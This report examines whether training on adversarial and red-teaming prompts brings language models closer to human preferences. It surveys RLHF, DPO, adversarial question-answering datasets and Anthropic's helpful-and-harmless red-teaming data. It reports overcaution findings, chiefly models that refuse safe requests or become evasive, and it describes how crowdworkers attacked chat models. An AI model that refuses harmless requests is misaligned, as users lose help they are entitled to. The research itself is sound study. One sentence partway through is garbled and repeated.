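# Adversarially generated training prompts and alignment with human preferences

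## What preference training is and where adversarial prompts enter it

Preference training is a stage of language model development that moves the model towards answers people prefer to the alternatives. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A version of the same model that had also gone through preference training and related stages gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

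Preference training uses prompts, the questions and instructions to which the model must respond. Developers usually take them from real users or pay people to write them. They can also use adversarial prompts, which a person or a second language model writes or selects because the current model handles them badly. Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults, produces many such prompts. It is an open question whether training on them brings a model closer to human preference judgements than training on ordinary prompts does.

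In this report, the answering model is the model being trained, which some papers call the policy, defender or solver. The prompt generator is the person or model that writes the answering model's prompts, also called the adversary, attacker, creator or challenger.

### From preferences to a training signal

The classic method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine sampled responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a set of preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one,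 so nine responses yield 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 responded to 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the responses, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

The link between pairs and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests between two items. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

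$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean that raters would choose each response half the time. With a one-point lead, 73% of raters would choose the higher-scoring response, and with a three-point lead, 95% would. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

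This formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt therefore leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma. This matters for several methods discussed later, which look for weaknesses by comparing scores across prompts.

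The scores are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%.

With a reward model in hand, the training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(\bar r_{\pi}(x)-\beta\,d_{\pi}(x)\Big).$$

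Here $\pi$ is the answering model, $D$ is the set of training prompts, $|D|$ is the number of prompts in it, and $\bar r_{\pi}(x)$ is the average score of the model's responses to prompt $x$. The term $d_{\pi}(x)$ is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities over responses to $x$ have drifted from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that drift. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for the kind of response it learned from, and because without it the answering model may end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

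### DPO and GRPO

Two later methods recur in the experiments on adversarial prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the answering model on preference pairs directly. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

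Suppose a user asks for help declining a wedding invitation, and raters prefer a warm reply to a curt one. Under the starting model, the warm reply has a log-probability of −40 and the curt one −35. Partway through training, these are −38 and −36, so the warm reply has gained 2 and the curt one has lost 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.55$, down from $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ before training. The loss has fallen even though the curt reply is still more probable, because it depends on how the log-probabilities have changed since the start. If the shifts had gone the other way, the loss would have risen to 0.85, and the pair would have changed the model more at the next step. DPO therefore already gives more weight to pairs that the model gets wrong, but only among the pairs in its dataset.

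Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The answering model produces a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in that paper. Each response's training weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If one response in eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, that response gets a weight of about 2.6. If four in eight succeed, each success gets a weight of 1. If all eight earn 0, every weight is 0 and the prompt doesn't push the model towards better answers. Lambert notes that the hardest prompts can be the valuable ones in GRPO, provided a few samples succeed.

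Preference training is now one part of a larger sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The preferences often come from humans only indirectly. Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO-style training contain judgments from a strong language model. The developers of two 2025 open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model of the same family.

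### Why the choice of prompts matters

The whole objective is an average over $D$. A kind of request that makes up 2% of $D$ gets 2% of the weight, and a kind that is missing gets none, so the model's behaviour on it comes from generalisation. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, object to the standard practice of fixing the prompts in advance and treating them all alike, because a prompt's usefulness changes as the model learns.

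InstructGPT offers some evidence that the choice of training prompts makes a large difference. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks written as instructions. They compared the results with their own imitation-trained model, which had seen only 13,000 prompts. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the FLAN model's output 29.8% of the time and the T0 model's 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues point to a mismatch of tasks. The public collections lean towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The example answers also differed, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the prompts. Still, a small set that resembled real use beat far larger ones that did not. Adversarial prompts could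 therefore help or hurt, because they are chosen for a property other than resemblance to real use.

### The case for adversarial prompts, and the case against

The argument for adversarial prompts is that they concentrate training on what the model gets wrong. If a model fails on 2% of ordinary prompts, a random batch of 100 contains about two failures, and the other 98 prompts mostly exercise things the model can already do. A prompt generator that finds a failure half the time supplies about 50 in a batch of the same size. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* that prompt collections made in advance often miss the situations in which a model most needs to improve, and that training on a fixed set can stall once the reward model no longer separates good responses from better ones. They want the prompts to change each round to target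 the model's current weaknesses.

However, such prompts may be unrepresentative, and this matters more because the drift penalty in the objective above is also an average over $D$. If $D$ consists of attacks, the penalty keeps the model near its starting behaviour on attacks, but nothing directly restrains it on ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe. One likely result is over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

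A model can score low on a prompt because no good answer exists. A generator rewarded for low scores can therefore do as well with a garbled or impossible request as with one that exposes a real weakness, unless something else in its reward rules that out. The model learns little from such unanswerable prompts, since every response is about equally bad. Ye and colleagues therefore aim for prompts that are neither too hard nor too easy. They select them by the reward gap, which is the difference between the best and the worst (or average) reward among sampled responses to one prompt.

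The worry about wrong scores seems to me-free inspection the most serious of the three.

Wrong scores are probably the most serious of these problems. A low score can mean that the response was bad or that the reward model misjudged it, and a search for low scores finds both. If the answering model fails on 2% of prompts and the reward model wrongly marks down good responses on another 2%, half of the prompts the search finds are ones the answering model handled well. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, preference pairs also do not determine how scores compare between prompts, so a low average score on one prompt may have nothing to do with the quality of the responses. The reward gap avoids this second problem because it compares responses to the same prompt.

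### Three results that share a name

Papers report an "alignment gain" for results that can come apart.

- **Fewer harmful responses under attack.** The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a response judged harmful. Zheng and colleagues work with this meaning: their reward is the probability that a classifier labels the response safe.
- **A higher win rate on ordinary prompts.** The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer a model's response to a reference model's. Ye and colleagues report a rise from 51.6% to 60.1% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 challenging prompts drawn from real users' queries. The rater there is a judge model, a language model that stands in for people, with a reliability that needs separate testing.
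- **Closer agreement with human judgements case by case.** People give a verdict on each case, and the measure is how often the model's behaviour matches it.

Attack success rates and win rates both leave out detail. If people think a model should answer 50 of 100 requests and refuse the other 50, a model that refuses all 100 has an attack success rate of zero but matches human judgment only half the time. A model's win rate can rise from 50 in 100 to 60 in 100 when it wins 20 new cases and loses ten that it used to win.

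One round of training improved InstructGPT on some of these measures but not others. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

### The comparison that would answer the question

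A fair test trains two copies of one model, one on adversarial prompts and the other on an equal number of ordinary prompts, with the same method, drift penalty and source of preference labels. If developers add adversarial prompts to an existing set, the control copy needs as many extra ordinary prompts, because otherwise the additional data could explain any gain.

Both copies then answer both kinds of prompt. The ordinary test prompts should come from users whose prompts neither copy trained on, as they did for InstructGPT. Adversarial prompts selected against one model put that model at a disadvantage. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, includes questions that its makers selected because GPT-3 got them wrong. InstructGPT still beat GPT-3 on the remaining questions, but its lead was a couple of percentage points smaller. A generator that targeted neither copy,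 or both equally, would avoid this bias.

Human raters should compare the responses without knowing which copy of the model wrote each one, and there must be enough comparisons. With 805 independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error around an even split is about 3.5 percentage points. A gain only on adversarial tests would suggest that training fixed particular weaknesses, while a gain on both kinds of test would support the stronger claim that searching for failures improves the model in general. Measuring case-by-case agreement also requires people to judge the right behaviour for each prompt, because a preference between two responses does not show whether either was acceptable.

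Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, come close to this design. They ranked about 61,000 prompts by the average reward of a model's sampled responses, then trained with DPO on the hardest quarter and, separately, on random samples of the same size from the rest. For one eight-billion-parameter model, training on the hard prompts led to a win rate of 24.2%, compared with 29.5% for the easier ones, after adjusting for the advantage of longer answers. A stronger model of the same size showed almost no difference. However, the hard prompts came from an ordinary collection and were not generated to attack the model, and a judge model decided the wins on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions.

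## Questions written to defeat question-answering models

Several years before InstructGPT, researchers were paying people to write questions that question-answering models would get wrong. Most of these experiments used reading comprehension, where a model must pick out the words in a short passage that answer a question. These questions have correct answers, so it's easy to tell whether the model failed, which made the experiments cleaner than those in preference training usually are.

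In an early version, *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited writers from Quizbowl, a trivia competition whose questions begin with hard clues and end with easy ones. An interface showed writers the model's top five guesses as they wrote and highlighted the words that mattered most to the prediction. In one example, the model could identify Johannes Brahms from the phrase "Variations on a Theme", but failed when the writer put the title into German. Human players answered 84.2% of standard questions correctly and 89.7% of adversarial ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The accuracy of a neural model that the writers had not targeted fell from 54.1% to 32.4%. The questions were therefore hard for models but not for people, though Wallace and colleagues used them only for testing.

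### Beat the AI

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used such questions for training. A writer read a Wikipedia passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer. The target model, which the writer was trying to beat, then gave its own answer. An F1 score measured the word overlap between the two answers, from 0 for none to 100 for a perfect match. For example, "New York City" scores 80 if the correct answer is "New York". If the model scored above 40, it won and the writer had to try again. Writers earned two dollars for a batch of up to five questions that beat the model.

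To catch unanswerable questions and wrongly marked answers, Bartolo and colleagues had three other people try each test question and kept it only if at least one of them gave the marked answer. Between 83% and 88% of questions passed. They removed all the work of writers with very poor records, but did not check the training questions individually, so the training sets probably kept a fair number of faulty questions.

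Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure against three target models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, in order of increasing strength. BiDAF is an older design without the large-scale pretraining of the other two. Writers beat BiDAF on 59% of attempts and RoBERTa on 44%. The researchers collected 10,000 training questions against each model. The control was 10,000 questions about the same passages from SQuAD, a standard collection that people wrote without a target model. The table gives F1 scores for fresh copies of RoBERTa after training on each set. Natural Questions is a separate collection, also made without a target model.

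| Training questions | SQuAD test | BiDAF test | BERT test | RoBERTa test | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SQuAD) | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training on the BiDAF questions lowered the SQuAD score by 2.8 points and raised scores on the adversarial tests by 10 to 18 points. The gain on Natural Questions is less certain, because repeated runs of the control varied by about three points. Stronger target models produced worse training sets overall. Training on the questions that beat RoBERTa lowered the SQuAD score by more than ten points, with almost no extra gain on the adversarial tests.

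A likely reason is that writers had to move further from ordinary questions to beat a stronger model. Bartolo and colleagues examined 100 questions from each set and found that the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions but only 8% of the questions written to beat BiDAF. Questions that beat the stronger models more often needed outside knowledge or several steps of inference.

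The answering model must also be capable enough to learn from hard questions. BiDAF scored 54.3 on SQuAD after ordinary training but only about 20 after training on any of the adversarial sets.

The loss on ordinary questions disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues trained on both ordinary and adversarial questions. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on the full SQuAD set of about 88,000 questions, and 86.5 when they added 10,000 questions written against RoBERTa. Its score on test questions written against RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 45.9.

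Some of the weaknesses were specific to a single training run. The BERT test questions were ones the original BERT had failed, so it got none of them exactly right. A BERT retrained on the same data with a different random seed got about 19% right.

### A randomised comparison

The SQuAD control matched the adversarial sets in size and passages, but different people had written it, with different pay and instructions. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues removed the difference in writers by randomly assigning 741 people to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (also a pretrained model), and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same passages, wrote five questions for each and earned 75 cents per passage. Writers facing a model earned another 15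 cents for every question it got wrong.

For the BERT comparison, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number from each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same writers had produced, whether or not they fooled BERT. The third, the control, contained questions from the writers who had no model to fool.

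Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but worsened them on most other collections. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of the questions Bartolo and colleagues had collected to defeat RoBERTa, compared with 12.8% for a control trained on ordinary questions. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it scored 33.8% and the control scored 44.0%. When BERT was the answering model, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of 12 outside collections, with a lead of more than ten percentage points on six. The clearest exception was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 34.1% after adversarial training and 24.4% after ordinary training, but a model had also been used to filter easy questions out of DROP.

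The random draw did about as well as the successful attacks on the test collected against RoBERTa (21.3%) and better on NewsQA (39.5%). Keeping only the questions that fooled the model therefore reduced accuracy elsewhere for almost no gain. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

Keeping only successful attacks may do harm partly because faulty questions fool models too, and so make up a larger share of the successes. Validators checked only about a fifth of the questions in this study. Selection may also do harm by narrowing the subject matter. In validation sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary writers' questions began with "when", compared with 103 in the random draw and only 50 among the successful attacks, probably because BERT was good at dates. A model trained on those successes gets little practice with a kind of question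 that users often ask.

Adding ordinary questions helped, as it did in *Beat the AI*. When Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to each training set, models trained on the adversarial set matched the control models on more of the outside collections, though not all.

### What happens over many rounds

Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of questions against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds to see whether the benefits take more rounds to appear. They used natural language inference, a task where the model decides whether a sentence follows from a passage. One group of writers had no model to fool, another tried to fool the same model throughout, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the examples collected so far. Each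 group wrote 11,000 sentences about the same ten passages. The researchers kept a sentence only if three other people agreed on its label or, after two more people labelled it, four out of five agreed.

The test contained almost 1,000 examples that experts had written without a model. Models trained on ordinary examples did best for the first four rounds, then levelled off while models trained on adversarial examples kept improving. After 20 rounds, training on examples written against the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people, and 26% fewer errors than ordinary training. Training on examples written against the fixed model also beat ordinary training, but by a smaller margin. An adversarial example cost about twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues judged it the better use of money in the long run.

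This looks like the opposite of what Kaushik and colleagues found, but several differences between the studies could explain why, including the number of questions. Kaushik and colleagues trained on about three questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues trained on about 700. After four rounds, Wallace and colleagues had roughly 140 per passage, and ordinary examples still gave better results.

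The tests also measured different things. Wallace and colleagues tested on new sentences about the same ten passages, while the outside collections in the randomised study had different passages and often a different style of question. The advantage Wallace and colleagues found did not carry over to two outside collections, HANS and MNLI, either. All their models did about equally well on these, and no better than before the 20 rounds.

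That still leaves a difference between "no better" and the clear losses in the randomised study, which the starting model may explain. Wallace and colleagues began with a model already trained on three large collections of ordinary examples, so its training resembled the mixtures that reduced the losses for both Bartolo and Kaushik. The Wallace team's stricter label checks would also have removed more faulty examples.

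Together, the studies suggest that a large amount of adversarial writing covers a fixed subject more thoroughly than ordinary writing does, but doesn't make a model better on other subjects. However, this conclusion combines evidence from two tasks, and Wallace and colleagues say the long experiment still needs to be repeated on question answering.

### Replacing the writers with a generator

Writing adversarial questions by hand is slow and expensive. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a way to generate them automatically. The researchers trained BART, a text-generating model, on the 30,000 adversarial training questions from *Beat the AI* and 10,000 questions from SQuAD, so that it could write a question when given a passage and an answer. BART learned to imitate people who had beaten earlier models, but unlike many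 later prompt generators, it received no reward for beating the current one.

The generated questions often didn't match their intended answers, so the researchers ran six question-answering models on them. If at least five models gave the intended answer, the researchers kept it. If fewer did, but at least two models gave the same answer, that answer became the new label. The researchers discarded the remaining questions. Although the questions were meant to be too hard for models, relabelling them this way raised the F1 score of a RoBERTa model trained only on generated questions from 32.4 to 45.9 on the RoBERTa test.

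The work also compares two question generators, one trained on 10,000 SQuAD questions and the other on the 10,000 written against BiDAF. Each produced about 87,600 questions. Training on the adversarial generator's questions gave scores of 32.5 on the RoBERTa test and 80.4 on SQuAD, while training on the ordinary generator's gave 22.3 and 82.6. Questions written by people showed the same pattern of a large gain on adversarial questions and a small loss on ordinary ones.

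In the final test, the researchers randomly assigned new human attackers to one of four RoBERTa models without telling them which. For each model, 30 to 40 people wrote a total of 705 to 820 questions. They earned 20 cents per question, plus a 50-cent bonus for each one that beat the model if an expert confirmed it was valid. The validated error rate is the share of a person's questions that beat the model and passed this check, averaged over people so that prolific writers don't count more.

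| Training data | Validated error rate |
|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and human adversarial questions | 17.6% |
| The same, after 314,811 generated questions | 8.8% |
| The same, after those and 1.5 million generated from other passages | 12.3% |

Training on generated questions halved the rate at which people could beat the model. This is stronger evidence than a score on a fixed test because the attackers could adapt. Scores also rose on nine of 12 outside datasets. However, neither baseline received several hundred thousand extra ordinary questions, so some of the gain may come from volume alone. Adding another 1.5 million generated questions brought no further improvement, although with so few attackers the difference between success rates of 8.8% and 12.3% could be chance.

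### Recent comparisons

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses automatic attacks. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It varied the proportions of ordinary SQuAD questions and AddSent examples, which add a misleading sentence to the passage. With ELECTRA-small, the best balance came from 10% or 20% adversarial examples. Performance collapsed at 30% and above, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the quirks of AddSent. The exact proportions may not hold for other models or attacks, but the result fits the earlier finding that adversarial questions work best as an addition to ordinary ones.

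An important question for newer language models is whether the gains from adversarial training extend beyond the attack that produced the training data. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 3,678 altered maths problems. Both imitation of correct solutions and DPO lowered its failure rate, but this was measured on alterations from the system that had produced the training problems. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, trained on difficult rewordings of factual questions, also became more consistent on rewordings by three other models. The paper found that the model had become steadier on facts it already knew and had not simply learned new ones.

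In *DéjàQ* (2026), further training on generic maths problems made a model worse, while training on generated problems chosen for how much the model could learn from them made it better. An adversarial set can therefore look good if the ordinary set used as a control is badly chosen.

### What depends on having a correct answer

The drop in performance on ordinary questions could well occur in preference training too. But much of the method does not carry over, because it relies on each question having a correct answer. Comparing the words in the model's answer with those in the correct answer immediately showed the writer whether the model had failed, and other people could check a question by answering it. The answering model then learned directly from the correct answer.

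There is no single correct way to decline a wedding invitation, and a reply that loses a comparison can still be good, so it is less clear when a prompt has made the model fail. Prompts like this are also harder to check. If five people give different answers to a question about the date of a treaty, the question is probably faulty and researchers can drop it. If they disagree about whether a reply is too blunt, they may have different preferences. Dropping every prompt that causes such disagreement would leave a training set without the cases on which people differ.

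Automation weakens the check on answers, even for factual questions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an automatic search for trivia questions that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gets wrong, using the 70-billion-parameter version as the reference. If the larger model is mistaken, a correct answer from the smaller one can count as a failure. A reward model's mistakes are even harder to catch, because nobody can look up the right score.

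## Human red-teaming in preference datasets

In 2022, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind paid people to attack chat models and used the results to train them. There were no correct answers to check responses against, so much depended on what the companies asked people to judge. Anthropic asked which of two responses was more harmful. DeepMind asked which response people preferred and, in a separate task, whether a response had broken a particular rule.

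### How Anthropic collected its data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the chosen one.

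In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything text-based and picked the more helpful and honest response. Anthropic warned them that the assistant might invent websites and statistics, and told them it should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. In the red-teaming task, workers tried to make the assistant behave badly and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined, hoping that varied data and the judgement of many people would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

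The data came in three stages, as Anthropic's models improved.

| Model that workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The first model, before any preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The first model, with a reward model picking the best of several samples (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

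Red-teaming supplied about 27% of the comparisons, nearly all from attacks on the weakest model. Anthropic updated the model for the helpfulness task but hardly at all for red-teaming, although the results of the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues had supported regular updates.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 workers, but about 50 workers made 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Others asked for dangerous technical instructions, and the researchers doubted that these workers could tell whether the answers would work.

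People often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and three other people rated 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among the four was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Labels for the preference pairs were noisy too. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of a sample of 320 comparisons, roughly ten points below the rate at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other.

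### What the attacks did for the models

Anthropic trained reward models on the comparisons and used those models for reinforcement learning. The training prompts included 137,000 from the dataset and 369,000 that a language model wrote after seeing about ten good human examples. Bai and colleagues found that the answering model learned about equally fast from both sources. However, the generator only imitated human prompts and was not rewarded for finding failures.

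Models trained on both the helpfulness and red-teaming data were still very helpful, and crowdworkers found them far harder to attack than models trained only on the helpfulness data. This is good evidence that the red-teaming data reduced harmful responses. However, the two halves of the data differed in the question raters answered as well as in the prompts, and Anthropic didn't train a model on ordinary prompts with harmfulness labels. The improvement could have come from the adversarial prompts, the harmfulness labels or both.

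Ganguli and colleagues also tested trained models against new attacks, assigning attackers to models at random without telling them which model they faced. Models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, according to the reward model's scores, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The attackers' ratings are probably the better evidence, since reinforcement learning had trained these models to score well on the same reward model.

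By both measures, sampling 16 responses and keeping the least harmful gave strong protection. Ganguli and colleagues thought this was largely because the resulting models were evasive.

### The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

To see how far the two halves of HH conflicted, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all red-teaming in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one half did far worse than chance (50%) on the other half.

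Annotators comparing responses to a request for help breaking into a house would prefer a detailed plan if they were judging helpfulness and a refusal if they were judging harmlessness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons learns to score detailed answers higher whatever the request, while one trained only on harmlessness comparisons may score refusals higher even for harmless questions, such as how to cook rice.

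Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons could learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, perhaps by first identifying the type of request. Larger models did this better. When Bai and colleagues gave the red-teaming comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model but only 1.5% for the largest.

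A good reward model did not remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because reinforcement learning can still improve one much faster than the other. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Simply refusing an attack probably gets a very good score, and refusing is easier to learn than being helpful. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

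Bai and colleagues also blamed their data collection. Attackers always continued from the worse response, so beyond the first turn the training data had no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests. The researchers wanted a model that would explain what was wrong with the request and perhaps talk the user out of it, and they compared such a model to a hostage negotiator. They had tried asking attackers to pick the less harmful response instead, but some workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while choosing against it. They still recommended that other developers collect data in which people mostly choose the better response.

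Anthropic's next method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept the human attacks among its prompts but changed the harmfulness labels. A language model judged harmfulness according to written principles, while humans still judged helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on the earlier human labels for harm, and *Constitutional AI* describes it as non-evasive. This suggests that the earlier assistants' evasiveness came more from the labels than from the adversarial prompts, although the new method differed in other ways too.

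### What the preferred responses contained

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an outside team (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined what HH was teaching models to prefer. They read a random tenth of the red-teaming conversations, about 4,200, and classified the response labelled less harmful in each.

- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The model refused for a safety reason, or explained why the subject was harmful.
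- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The response was harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The response did what the attacker wanted, and counted as better only because the alternative was worse.

These shares are approximate because the researchers classified the conversations themselves, with one person per conversation. But the large harmful share is expected when comparing responses to successful attacks, since both responses may be harmful and the label records only which is less so. Training on such a pair still pushes the model towards the less harmful response.

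Some of the prompts in HH weren't really adversarial. Workers asked about violent crime, but also about what to write in alphabet soup, and the dataset gives all of these prompts the same weight.

To measure the effect on behaviour, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models without extensive safety training. They taught each model to imitate the preferred responses and then applied DPO, using either the helpfulness half of HH or the whole dataset. They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. The table shows the share of responses that were refusals.

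| Model | Training data | Safe requests | Unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | All of HH | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | All of HH | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | All of HH | 26.0% | 62.5% |

GPT-2 refused 0.1% of unsafe requests after training on the helpfulness half alone, and 61.2% after training on both the helpfulness and red-teaming halves. The improvement is much smaller on an even mix of safe and unsafe requests, where GPT-2 would have chosen correctly between answering and refusing about 50% of the time after training on the helpfulness half, and 64% after training on both.

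Even the 64% figure may be too high, because Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so an apology for not understanding the question could count as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on all of HH, up from 0.1%. The models probably learned some of this apologizing from the failed responses in the dataset.

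The models also refused safe questions about some groups of people more often than about others. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe questions about discrimination that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming half of HH, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness half, so a model could learn to treat mentions of a group as a sign of an attack. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms reduced refusals of safe requests for GPT-2 and OPT, but not for Pythia. It also reduced refusals of unsafe requests for all three.

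Chehbouni and colleagues accept that helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict, as when a user wants instructions for killing someone. But refusing a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group protects nobody, and better data could reduce such refusals without making the model more dangerous. Of 100 prominent papers citing Bai and colleagues, about half mentioned the trade-off, often treating it as a consequence of making models safe rather than a possible result of crude objectives or poor data.

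More recently, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of 321,600 samples from HH as having noisy labels. That is close to the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed, although a disagreement doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. The paper also argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. If so, adversarial prompts probably add more bad labels than the same number of ordinary ones, because attackers often look for such prompts.

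### Sparrow and its separate rules

DeepMind's approach with Sparrow, a chat model that could search the web and show evidence for its answers, avoided one of HH's main problems. In one task, participants talked to Sparrow and chose the response they preferred. In the other, DeepMind gave participants a specific rule, such as one against threatening statements, and asked them to trick Sparrow into breaking it. People then judged whether Sparrow had broken the rule.

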